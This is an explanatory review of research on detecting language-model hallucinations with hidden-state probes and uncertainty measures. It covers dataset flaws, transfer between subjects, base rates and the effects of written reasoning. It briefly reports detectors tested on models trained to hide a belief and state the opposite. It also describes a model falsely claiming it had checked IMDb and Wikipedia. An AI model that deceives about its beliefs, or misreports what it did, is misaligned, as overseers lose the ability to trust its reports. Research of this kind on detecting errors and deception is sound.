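A linear probe on a single layer doesn't capture how the hidden state changes across layers. Each layer adds an update to the hidden state it receives. In *ICR Probe*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much different parts of the model contribute to these updates, and trained a probe on how the contributions change from layer to layer. They report that it detects hallucinations better than earlier methods and uses far fewer parameters.

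Salehmohamed and colleagues also found that added complexity helped. The best of their five designs used attention, the mechanism by which language models relate tokens to one another, to combine hidden states from all layers and tokens. But their simpler designs first averaged the hidden states over all tokens, which mixes the few tokens that determine the answer with the rest. None of the five was an ordinary linear probe at the best layer and token.

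Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) included that comparison in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on three datasets that supply both right and wrong answers: TruthfulQA and two sets of dialogues. The models only read these answers, and the researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token. A linear probe with a penalty on large weights had an average AUROC of 0.952 at the best layer.

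None of the researchers' twelve more complex designs improved on this result. Eleven have comparable scores, from 0.680 to 0.890, and the other is a method for transferring a probe to new data. Each was a test version meant to isolate one idea, so they do not represent the best that complex probes can do. A small neural network trained on the same hidden states also averaged 0.952, so extra complexity did not help here, but it did not necessarily hurt. ICR Probe scored only 0.578, but its designers intended it for text that the model generates itself.

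The choice of layer mattered only moderately. Always using the middle layer gave an AUROC of 0.941, and averaging the predictions from five good layers gave 0.954. Detection was easier in larger models, with AUROC approaching 0.98 for a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

Lee and colleagues conclude that a single direction in the hidden states accounts for most of the signal. They compute it as the difference between the average hidden states of wrong and right answers. A response's position along this direction alone gave an AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.952 for the full probe and 0.5 for guessing. Removing the direction from the hidden states lowered the AUROC to 0.499.

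The drop to chance is weaker evidence than it seems, because it would happen with any data. Removing the direction gives both groups the same average in the training data. The slope of the logistic loss at zero weights is proportional to the difference between the averages, so the slope becomes zero. Since this loss has only one minimum, that minimum is at zero weights, and the best remaining probe gives every response the same score.

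The numbers outside the direction can still be useful for removing noise. Suppose the first of two numbers is 1 higher in wrong answers, the second has the same average in right and wrong answers, and both contain the same random noise. A wrong answer with noise of 3 is then (4, 3), and a right answer with noise of 5 is (5, 5). The first number alone makes the right answer look more likely to be wrong. Subtracting the second number from the first removes the noise, leaving 1 for every wrong answer and 0 for every right one.

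Most of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952 seems to be of this kind, since a method that uses only the averages and an estimate of how the numbers vary together reached 0.920. The result is good evidence that a straight boundary is enough for such answers, but not that one can ignore everything outside a single direction.

### Truth, confidence or familiarity?

A probe that separates right from wrong answers may be detecting truth, the model's confidence in its answer, or its familiarity with the subject. The three usually coincide, because models tend to be confident and right about familiar subjects. But if a model confidently repeats a misconception about a famous person, only a truth detector would flag it. A familiarity detector would instead flag correct statements about obscure people. Even a truth detector could only compare an answer with what the model has stored.

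Part of the signal is probably the model's familiarity with the subject of the question. Orgad and colleagues' probes reached AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.77 on TriviaQA at the end of the question, before the model had started its answer. At that point the hidden state can reflect how likely the model is to know the answer, as P(IK) does, but not whether a particular answer is right. Obeso and colleagues cite research from 2025 that found directions in the hidden states that indicate whether a model knows a person or thing and influence whether it answers or abstains.

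Some of Azaria and Mitchell's examples also suggest this. SAPLMA gave "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" a 99% chance of being true. Misspelling the name as "Duarnt" lowered this to 71%, and replacing "basketball player" with the rare word "basketeer" lowered it to 5%. All three sentences make the same claim, but the last two use less familiar words.

Other examples from the same study are more consistent with SAPLMA detecting truth. OPT assigned "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times higher than "The world is round and rotates", presumably because the false sentence is short and common. SAPLMA gave the false sentence a 3% chance of being true and the true one 62%. But a whole sentence's probability is a poor measure of confidence because it depends so heavily on length and wording. The researchers also tested only a few such examples.

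A stronger test compares right and wrong answers to the same question, which keeps familiarity with the subject constant. Lee and colleagues used datasets that allow this comparison, and probes did very well on them. But the wrong answers in such datasets may also differ from the right ones in style. Answer length alone gave AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.61, so length doesn't explain the result, but a probe could use other differences in style. In a small pilot, the direction learned from supplied answers did no better than chance on Qwen's own answers.

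Having the probe choose among 30 responses avoids both problems, because all the responses answer the same question and come from the same model. It also partly separates truth from confidence, since the probe sometimes preferred a right answer that the model gave less often than a wrong one. This is the best evidence here that hidden states contain information about whether an answer is true, beyond how likely the model is to give it.

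Confidence still seems to account for much of what probes detect. When Orgad and colleagues tested probes on a different dataset from the one they were trained on, most beat chance but rarely beat the raw scores of the answer's tokens, which directly measure confidence. Obeso and colleagues found that entropy outperformed the linear probe on TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, 0.94 to 0.92. The probe outperformed entropy on that model's long factual answers, 0.85 to 0.74, so it must detect more than next-token uncertainty there.

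Orgad and colleagues also trained probes to predict how the model's answers to a question would vary over 30 samples. The probes identified questions that drew more than ten different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROCs were only 0.59 to 0.67. Hidden states therefore seem to show much more clearly that a model is guessing than that it is consistently wrong. A probe that mainly detects guessing would catch much the same errors as repeated sampling with a small fraction of the computation, but it would also miss many of the same errors.

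## How reliable are these detectors outside their test sets?

Researchers usually test a probe on held-out questions from its training dataset. These questions share the training data's subject and format, and in many datasets half of the answers are wrong. A product's users ask about other things, and a good model answers most of their questions correctly. A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 on its test set may therefore be much less useful in practice.

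### Datasets that give away the answer

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets, using 12 open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. It found a flaw in four of the datasets (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions). Their prompts contain both a right and a wrong ready-made answer, so a detector can succeed by picking up differences in wording, whatever the model has learned.

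To measure this, the researchers built a score that doesn't use the model. It compares the words in the wrong answer with those in the reference answer, giving rare words more weight. Its AUROC on HaluEval was 0.98. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B, the only model on which they ran all 22 methods. DRIFT is their own probe, which compares hidden states from four layers. Activation variance measures how much hidden states differ across ten sampled answers.

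| AUROC | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (no model) | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.77 | not applicable |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

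The best evidence of the flaw is that DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval fell from 0.96 to 0.62 in a second run, where the model wrote its own answers. The word-overlap score's 0.98 is weaker evidence because computing that score requires the reference answer, which no real detector has. A classifier trained only on the wording of single answers would be a fairer control. The flaw didn't help every method. SAPLMA, tested here as a linear probe instead of the original small neural network, was close to chance on HaluEval.

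In the other two datasets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, a model wrote the answers freely. On HaluBench, SAPLMA and DRIFT each averaged 0.88 over the 12 models, while SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.56. On Llama 3.3 70B, most methods that need no labeled answers scored between 0.50 and 0.68. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe several of these as near chance, which is a little harsh because guessing would rarely score above 0.61, even on a test of only 100 answers, half of them wrong.

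The 0.88 also calls for caution because a language model labeled the HaluBench answers, so the probes may have learned to predict that model's judgments, including its mistakes. The word-overlap score was also higher on HaluBench than on MedHallu and TruthfulQA, two of the datasets with the flaw, so some of HaluBench's labels may be predictable from wording too.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu included six of their own methods in the comparison, but the results do not particularly favor those methods. A simpler probe that used the hidden states directly, without DRIFT's comparison between layers, did slightly better than DRIFT on average. More worryingly, some of their figures conflict. For example, DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu is 0.55 in the main results and 0.89 in a table of checks.

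### Conflicting results on RAGTruth

RAGTruth tests whether answers are faithful to supplied documents, using unsupported passages marked by human annotators. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's results, all but two methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it. The exceptions were activation variance at 0.78 and a probe called PRISM at 0.39. They nevertheless conclude that every method scored within that range, which would mean that hidden states contain almost no information about faithfulness.

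The evaluation used 500 RAGTruth responses, 100 of them for testing. With about 30% of the test responses in the smaller class, a detector that guesses would get an AUROC between 0.38 and 0.62 in 19 tests out of 20. The differences between most of the methods are therefore too small to show which is better. But a detector with a true AUROC of 0.8 would rarely score as low as guessing, even on a sample this small, so the low scores need another explanation.

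Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, got very different results on the same benchmark. They had a separate model read the documents, the question and the finished response, averaged its middle-layer hidden states over the response, and trained a linear probe on the averages. With four models as readers, the AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894 on 2,700 test responses. Asking the same four models whether the response contained anything unsupported gave an AUROC between 0.418 and 0.728. They also list a score of 0.803 for SAPLMA, taken from earlier work that used responses from a single model.

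The most obvious difference is the amount of training data. Rathmayr and colleagues used 15,090 labeled responses, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu used about 400. On Llama 3.3 70B, DRIFT has 49,164 weights to fit, so it could easily memorize 400 examples. Even with 15,090 responses, Rathmayr and colleagues' probe scored 0.087 to 0.202 higher on its training data than on new data. They cut this gap to about 0.01 by restricting the probe to 512 combinations of the hidden state's numbers.

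Compression may also have contributed. Hussain and Kantarcioglu stored almost all their models at 4 bits per weight to fit them in memory. Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally ran a model at a different numerical precision from the one used to train the probe, and the probe's AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. Hussain and Kantarcioglu apparently did not mix precisions this way, but the accident shows how sensitive probes can be to such details.

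The higher figures also have a weakness. The test responses came from six models with very different hallucination rates, from under 10% of responses for GPT-4 to over 50% for weaker models, so a probe could beat chance just by recognizing a weak model's style. Leaving a model out of the training data lowered the AUROC by only about 0.02, which suggests that style is not the main source of the signal. On summaries alone, the AUROC was lower, at 0.770 to 0.838. Overall, the low RAGTruth scores in *PARALLAX* look more like a result of its setup than a limit on what hidden states contain.

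### From one subject to another

A probe gives weight to anything that separates right from wrong answers in its training data. Suppose one number in the hidden state is high for errors on every subject, and another is high for rare names. A probe trained on trivia, where rare names tend to go with errors, uses both numbers. In medicine, almost every answer contains a rare drug name, so the same probe may flag correct answers as errors.

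If the second number is equally high for all drugs, every medical answer becomes more suspect by the same amount. Their ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but far too many answers cross the threshold. If the number varies from drug to drug for reasons unrelated to errors, it adds noise to the ranking, and the AUROC falls too. A developer can fix the first problem by resetting the threshold on some labeled medical answers, but the second requires a new probe.

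Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on each of their six datasets and tested it on the other five. Only two of the 30 combinations had an AUROC above 0.60. The probe trained on HaluBench scored 0.80 on HaluBench itself, 0.60 on TruthfulQA and 0.52 on RAGTruth. The best transfer was from HaluEval to HaluBench, at 0.73. Word overlap also predicts the labels well on both datasets, so the probe may have transferred because it responds to wording. The datasets differ in format and kind of error as well as subject, so these tests can't show how much of the drop in AUROC comes from the change of subject.

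*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained classifiers on the activity of individual neurons in six fields of knowledge and tested each classifier on all six, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In every model, the classifiers did worse outside their own field. The paper concludes that hallucinations in different fields involve different neurons. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that detectors do well in the domain they were trained on and poorly elsewhere.

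One proposed remedy is to add a prompt that directs the model to focus on whether the text is true. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced this method, called PRISM, in *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*. The prompt makes the difference between true and false text more prominent in the hidden states and more consistent across subjects, so a probe trained on one subject is more likely to work on another. Zhang, Yu and colleagues report that the prompts significantly improved existing detectors on new domains.

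In *PARALLAX*, PRISM did worse than SAPLMA on TruthfulQA, HaluBench and RAGTruth. This is weak evidence about transfer, because each probe was trained and tested on the same dataset. *PARALLAX* also uses its own version of PRISM, which may differ from the original, since it cites PRISM under a title and authors that don't match the published paper.

More varied training data may help as well. Obeso and colleagues' linear probes, trained mainly on long answers about many topics, also worked well on medicine and mathematics. A developer should still test a detector on labeled answers from the product's own field.

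### Probes that fail on the word "not"

A probe can also fail on the topic it was trained on if it has learned something other than truth. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) rebuilt SAPLMA on LLaMA 30B with Azaria and Mitchell's sentences and tested it on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." Accuracy was 81 to 83% on the original science facts, depending on the layer, but 37 to 41% on the negations, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy would have been about 18% if negation had no effect on the probe's predictions, so the probe accounted for negation only partly.

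Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original science facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated science facts rose to only 53 to 60%. They also tested Burns and colleagues' method, which needs no labels, on pairs made of a sentence and its negation, and it was right 50 to 57% of the time. At two of the three layers, it had only learned which sentence in each pair contained the negation.

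They see a more general problem behind these failures. A probe needs training sentences that people can confidently label as true or false. Among such sentences, truth nearly coincides with other properties, such as being widely believed or easy to verify online. A probe that tracked one of these properties instead of truth would pass the usual tests but fail on common misconceptions and obscure facts, where a detector is most needed.

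Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that a probe's output need not be what the model believes. They compare it to someone who accurately forecasts share prices by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not his beliefs. This objection matters for finding out whether a model is lying, but less for catching hallucinations, where a developer only needs the flags to be correct. Levinstein and Herrmann regard whether models have beliefs as an empirical question.

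Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained the failure on negations in 2024. Let t be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. They found that truth affects the hidden state along two directions, *a* and *b*:

t*a* + tp*b*

This is t(*a* + *b*) for affirmative sentences and t(*a* − *b*) for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences therefore learns the direction *a* + *b*, and a negated sentence's position along that direction is t(|*a*|² − |*b*|²). This has the wrong sign if *b* is longer than *a*, which would explain accuracy below 50%. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences cancels *b* and leaves *a*, which works for both.

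This solves the problem of negation, but other properties could still coincide with truth. Bürger later helped test for three of them in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026). The paper builds datasets in which the false answer is the more likely one, agrees with the beliefs of a character the model is playing, or follows an instruction that the true answer breaks. In an example of the last kind, the model must give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the true answer is "(13)" while the false one is "[11]".

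All eight earlier probes in the evaluation failed at least one of these tests, while a new linear probe passed all three. Its training data included simple facts with answers that conflicted with an instruction, so whether an answer followed the instruction no longer predicted whether it was true. Researchers can evidently remove such misleading correlations from the training data, but only the ones they think of.

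*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested detectors on 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief and state the opposite. Every detector based on hidden states or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. A hallucinating model is usually not lying, so these results don't measure how well the detectors catch ordinary factual errors.

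### Confident errors about facts the model knows

Detectors can track properties that correlate with truth instead of truth itself. Likelihood is the most important of these for hallucination, because a detector that tracks it misses errors the model makes confidently. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors on questions that the model could demonstrably answer.

Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B answered each question six times, and the answer counted as known if all six responses were right. When the models were asked the known questions again with a harmless change to the prompt, between 4 and 14% of their answers were wrong, depending on the model, dataset and prompt. Llama, for example, correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses.

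Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Across the models, including versions trained to follow instructions, between 9 and 43% of errors on questions whose answers the model knew fell on the confident side of the threshold.

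These confident errors recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict. On Natural Questions, with certainty measured by semantic entropy, 13 to 27% of the confident errors that occurred under either of two prompts occurred under both, compared with 4 to 10% for random sets of errors of the same size.

Confident errors put a ceiling on any detector based on uncertainty. Suppose a share c of the wrong answers have the same range of certainty as right answers. The detector can do no better than guess on those, so even if it ranks every other error perfectly, its AUROC is at most

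(1 − c) × 1 + c × 0.5 = 1 − c/2

If c is 30%, the ceiling is 0.85. More samples or a better measure of uncertainty can't raise it. To exceed it, the detector would need information about the answer other than the model's uncertainty.

A detector tuned on one kind of error can do worse than chance on another. In *PARALLAX*, activation variance had the highest AUROC of any method on RAGTruth, but only 0.27 on TruthfulQA. Hussain and Kantarcioglu explain that the models repeat the popular myths in TruthfulQA with little variation, so the method rated the false answers as more reliable than the true ones.

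Simhi and colleagues found that certainty-based methods detected hallucinations well in general but did much worse on confident ones, while linear probes did only slightly worse. Raising the share of confident errors in a probe's training data to 65% improved detection of these errors by 1 to 5% compared with existing methods. These results suggest that probes detect something beyond uncertainty, at least on questions the model can answer correctly.

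These errors are a small share of all the errors that these small models make. Llama knew the answers to 66% of the TriviaQA questions and got 5% of those wrong with natural prompts, or about 3.4% of all questions. It never gave the right answer to another 31%. Errors on known questions were therefore about a tenth of all errors, and confident errors on known questions were perhaps 1 to 4%. The share is probably larger in newer models, since Calderon and colleagues found that the best ones had stored nearly all the facts tested and failed mostly at recalling them. These figures also exclude confident errors about facts the model has learned wrongly. Simhi and colleagues caution that errors in ordinary use may differ, because they induced the errors with chosen prompts.

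### When wrong answers are rare

Even a detector that keeps its accuracy in a new setting can produce mostly false alarms there. If a share b of answers is wrong, and the detector flags a share t of wrong answers and f of right ones, the share of its flags that are correct is

bt / [bt + (1 − b)f]

In the earlier example, 5% of answers are wrong, and the detector catches 80% of those and flags 10% of the right ones. The share of flagged answers that are wrong is therefore 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%.

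Hallucination rates vary widely between subjects. *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of detection methods, found rates of 2.5% on common-sense questions, 74% on open-domain questions and 93% on science questions. The table shows the results of applying the same detector at each of these rates.

| Share of answers wrong | Flags per 1,000 answers | Flags that are correct | Unflagged answers that are wrong |
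|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 118 | 17% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 135 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 74% | 618 | 96% | 39% |
| 93% | 751 | 99% | 75% |

A flag is weak evidence that an answer is wrong when errors are rare. When errors are common, flagged answers are usually wrong, but many unflagged answers are wrong too. At the 93% error rate, three quarters of the answers that pass the detector are wrong.

Whether a 30% success rate is acceptable depends on what happens to the flagged answers. A person who reviews them would read 135 answers to find 40 errors, instead of 1,000 to find all 50. A system that withholds every flagged answer would lose 95 right answers to prevent 40 wrong ones. If right and wrong answers count equally, that lowers the net score by 5.5 points. Withholding helps only if the penalty for a wrong answer is at least 2.4 times the credit for a right one.

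A stricter threshold makes the flags more reliable. If 5% of answers are wrong and the detector still catches 80% of them, half of its flags will be correct only if it flags no more than 4.2% of right answers. In practice, a stricter threshold also misses more errors.

Rathmayr and colleagues' results show the effect in a real detector. With their largest reader model, the detector's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of errors caught and the share of flags that are correct, was 0.763 on all the test responses, 35% of which contained unsupported content. F1 was only about 0.40 for the two models whose responses contained hallucinations only about 10% of the time.

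Rarer errors might not explain the whole drop. If the probe caught 76% of errors in the full test, and 76% of its flags were correct, it would have an F1 of about 0.52 at a 10% error rate. The rest of the drop may be because the better models' errors are harder to spot. If so, a detector becomes less accurate as the model it monitors improves.

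## Does written reasoning hide the signs of an error?

Written reasoning often makes a model's answers more accurate, but it also changes the text and hidden states that detectors use. A wrong date may look like a confident answer when it follows a page of argument for it. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this by running the same detectors on the same models with and without step-by-step prompts.

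### Confident wrong answers in multiple-choice tests

The researchers began with a pilot on multiple-choice questions about science, common sense and academic subjects (MMLU). A model either answered at once or first wrote up to 512 tokens of reasoning, and they then recorded the probability it gave each option. The table shows the entropy of these probabilities, which is low when the model is sure, and how well the probabilities detect wrong answers, measured by AUROC.

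| Direct → step by step | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B, science | 67.4 → 87.9 | 0.68 → 0.05 | 0.78 → 0.70 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B, common sense | 59.3 → 72.4 | 0.83 → 0.05 | 0.73 → 0.68 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B, MMLU | 54.6 → 77.4 | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.72 → 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science | 90.5 → 97.7 | 0.24 → 0.07 | 0.86 → 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, common sense | 90.2 → 95.0 | 0.26 → 0.14 | 0.80 → 0.75 |
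| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 80.8 → 91.6 | 0.47 → 0.21 | 0.80 → 0.76 |

With written reasoning, both models became more accurate and much more certain, but AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.09. The DeepSeek model with reasoning was more certain than Llama with reasoning in every test, although it made more mistakes. Llama's accuracy is surprisingly high for such a small model, so the changes that came with reasoning are more informative than the absolute values.

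### Eight detectors with and without reasoning

The main experiment used trivia, questions about obscure subjects (PopQA), HaluEval's questions and news summaries. It covered Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B as well as the two models above. In one prompt, the researchers told the model to "Think about it step by step." In another, they asked which subproblems it must solve first, and in a third, they asked for several steps with as many basic operations as possible in each. The DeepSeek model reasons by default, so they forced it to leave its reasoning blank to get direct answers.

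The researchers graded every answer twice, once by matching words and once by comparing meanings. With eight detectors, this makes 768 comparisons, but the published tables cover only 726 because they omit one detector for the DeepSeek model and the news summaries. AUROC fell in 440 of those 726 comparisons, or about 61%.

| Detector | What it measures | Comparisons in which AUROC fell |
|---|---|---|
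| Verbalized Certainty | The confidence the model states when asked | 42 of 54 (78%) |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt version | The model's judgment of whether other samples support the answer | 68 of 96 (71%) |
| Sharpness | Token probabilities, adjusted for how concentrated the internal activity is | 68 of 96 (71%) |
| Perplexity | How improbable the tokens are on average | 64 of 96 (67%) |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction version | Whether other samples contradict the answer | 56 of 96 (58%) |
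| Hidden Score | Variation of the hidden states within one answer | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| EigenScore | Variation of the hidden states across 15 answers | 48 of 96 (50%) |
| Attention Score | The pattern of attention within one answer | 41 of 96 (43%) |

If reasoning made no difference, AUROC would fall in about half the comparisons by chance. The detectors that rely on the model's own judgment or on token probabilities therefore declined most. Cheng and colleagues conclude that methods based on internal states are vulnerable too, but they count perplexity and Sharpness among these methods. AUROC did not consistently fall for the two scores computed only from hidden states or attention within one answer.

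The overall result also depends on how answers are graded. For the seven detectors with complete results, AUROC fell in 66% of comparisons when answers were graded by word matching, but in only 53% when they were graded by meaning. The two methods can give very different scores, with one marking 37% of Llama 3.1 8B's step-by-step answers on HaluEval correct and the other 77%.

The next table shows the size of some changes, using word matching and the plain step-by-step prompt.

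| Direct → step by step | Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B, PopQA | DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.4 → 81.6 | 30.3 → 35.1 | 61.8 → 63.2 |
| AUROC, Verbalized Certainty | 0.64 → 0.59 | 0.77 → 0.65 | not reported |
| AUROC, SelfCheckGPT (prompt) | 0.77 → 0.69 | 0.65 → 0.54 | 0.73 → 0.63 |
| AUROC, perplexity | 0.76 → 0.70 | 0.75 → 0.73 | 0.54 → 0.51 |
| AUROC, SelfCheckGPT (contradiction) | 0.82 → 0.78 | 0.63 → 0.69 | 0.71 → 0.54 |
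| AUROC, EigenScore | 0.70 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.57 → 0.53 |

For Llama, written reasoning weakened methods that compare samples less than it weakened self-assessment. This was not true for the DeepSeek model, where the contradiction version of SelfCheckGPT fell almost to chance. Detectors that had beaten perplexity on direct answers often no longer did so with written reasoning, and in most settings their scores also became less well calibrated.

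### How an argument makes its conclusion look certain

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the problem with the question of when the Earth is closest to the Sun. The right answer is early January, but a model answers "during the summer" both with and without reasoning. A detector rates this answer as highly suspect when the model gives it directly, but as only average when the model reasons first.

The likely mechanism is that a model's final answer depends on the argument it has just written. If q is the question, r an argument and a an answer, then

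P(a | q) = Σ P(r | q) × P(a | q, r)

where the sum runs over all the arguments the model might write. Suppose 40% of them lead to summer and 60% to January, and the model states an argument's conclusion with a probability of 98%. Before any argument, summer has a probability of 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.02, or about 40%. After an argument for summer, it has 98%, exactly as January would after an argument for January. The model's uncertainty now lies in which argument it happened to write, and the probability of the final answer no longer reflects it. Sampling whole responses can still expose it, because about four in ten new arguments would lead to summer.

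Self-assessment can fail in the same way. A model with the subproblem prompt gave a wrong answer when asked for Walter Matthau's first film. The output included the claim that the answer was "based on reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", although the model had looked nothing up, and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. The right film, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of 15 further samples in one test and 1 of 20 in another.

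### Fewer errors, or better hidden ones?

AUROC can also fall without any error becoming harder to detect. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong when it answers directly. Of these wrong answers, 20 show signs of uncertainty, and a detector ranks all 20 as more suspect than every right answer. The other 10 are confident errors that look just like right answers. The AUROC is then (20 × 1 + 10 × 0.5)/30, or 0.83. If reasoning corrects 16 of the uncertain errors and changes nothing else, the AUROC drops to (4 × 1 + 10 × 0.5)/14, or 0.64, because 10 of the 14 remaining errors are confident ones.

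This probably explains part of the loss in the pilot, where reasoning removed up to three quarters of the errors. It can't explain much of the loss on TriviaQA, where accuracy barely changed. In the pilot, the DeepSeek model also gave higher probabilities to the answers still wrong after reasoning. A cleaner test would compare only the questions a model gets wrong both with and without reasoning to those it gets right both ways.

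A weaker detector may still miss fewer errors if there are fewer to catch. If a detector's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and it wrongly flags 10% of right answers, reasoning would cut the DeepSeek model's unflagged errors on the science questions from about 19 to 8 per 100 answers. Under the same assumptions, unflagged errors would rise slightly, from about 12 to 13, for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA with the prompt version of SelfCheckGPT. Reasoning therefore clearly helps where it corrects many answers, but it can do slight harm where it corrects few and the product relies on a detector.

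### Reading the reasoning as it unfolds

Cheng and colleagues left out detectors that need training, including probes, because these often work poorly on new tasks. Their results therefore show only that several measures that need no training pick up less information about errors. The hidden states may still contain that information.

In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the reasoning itself. They collected about 200,000 sentences of reasoning from three models on multi-hop questions and other hard reasoning tasks. Claude 4.5 labeled whether each sentence introduced something false or unsupported, and whether the reasoning up to that point had gone wrong overall. The labels can differ because a sentence may follow correctly from an earlier mistake.

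The first probe scores single sentences. It reads an average of the hidden states of the sentence's tokens, in which the last token counts about 2.7 times as much as the first. The second probe reads the same average together with the first probe's score, and gives a running score for the reasoning so far. Its training puts extra weight on the last sentence, where the verdict on the whole trace falls. If s is the sentence score and r the running score, training also adds a penalty proportional to

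max(0, s − r)² × s²

With s = 0.9 and r = 0.4, the penalty is 0.25 × 0.81, or about 0.20, so training pushes the running score to respond to a strong alarm. With s = 0.3 and r = 0.1, the penalty is only about 0.004, so weak alarms have little effect. There is no penalty when r is above s, and the running score can fall again if the model corrects itself.

| AUROC | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B |
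|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences, SAPLMA | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Single sentences, new probe | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Whole trace, LLM-Check | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Whole trace, new probe | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The Hidden and Attention Scores in the earlier experiment come from a method called LLM-Check. The new probe performs much better than LLM-Check, which suggests that hidden states still contain a lot of information that such formulas miss, at least in the DeepSeek model.

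Lu and colleagues report that the probe classified 78% of Llama's traces correctly, but flagging every trace would have scored nearly as well because about 73% of Llama's final answers were wrong. The labels may also make the task easier than it would be in use. Claude had access to whether the final answer was right when it labelled the traces, and the researchers removed traces whose labels broke their consistency rules.

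New errors became harder to spot as the reasoning went on. For Llama, the AUROC for single sentences fell from about 0.89 in the first third of a trace to 0.82 in the last. The running score tended to rise quickly after an error and fall only after several correct sentences, so it can still flag an answer after the model has corrected the error.

Neither study tested whether a probe trained on a reasoning model's outputs recovers the signal lost in the first experiment. Lu and colleagues had no direct answers to compare with, and their questions required several steps, unlike most trivia. To test this, researchers could train one probe on a model's direct answers and another on its reasoned answers to the same questions, then compare how well each detects the errors that occur in both modes.

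### Thinking before judging another text

Reasoning can help when the detector is a language model. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, had five Qwen3 models check texts with and without thinking. Some texts were factual passages, half of which had planted errors, and others described things that do not exist. The models could also reply that they were uncertain.

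Thinking helped the models locate the planted errors more accurately and correct more of them. One text had a Samsung television service running on webOS, and the model's reasoning included the fact that LG uses webOS while Samsung uses Tizen. Web search generally helped more than thinking.

On the invented subjects, thinking raised the detection score and made "uncertain" verdicts rarer. This fits the mechanism in the Sun example, since a model tends to state a verdict firmly after arguing for it. But every text in this group was false, so a firm "false" was always right, and the test can't show whether the models had become overconfident. In the main results, Qwen3-8B scored 96% on invented subjects in English but only 54% on the English passages, where guessing would score 50%, so it seems to have labeled almost everything false.

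### When users see a summary or no reasoning

Many companies show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and company reports, examines what an outsider can check in each case. In its example, a model is asked for the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. It answers 27, but the correct answer is 3.

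The full trace shows that the model took the remainder of 1024 to be 29 instead of 1, made three similar mistakes, and used the wrong values in later steps. A summary that mentions only the method and the result would leave out these errors. Anyone can still find that 27 is wrong by redoing the calculation, without seeing any reasoning.

| Possible check | Full reasoning | Summary | Answer only |
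|---|---|---|---|
| Find where the error began | Yes | Only if the summary includes that step | No |
| Compare the answer with the reasoning | Yes | Only with the parts shown | No |
| Recalculate or look up the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ask again and compare answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

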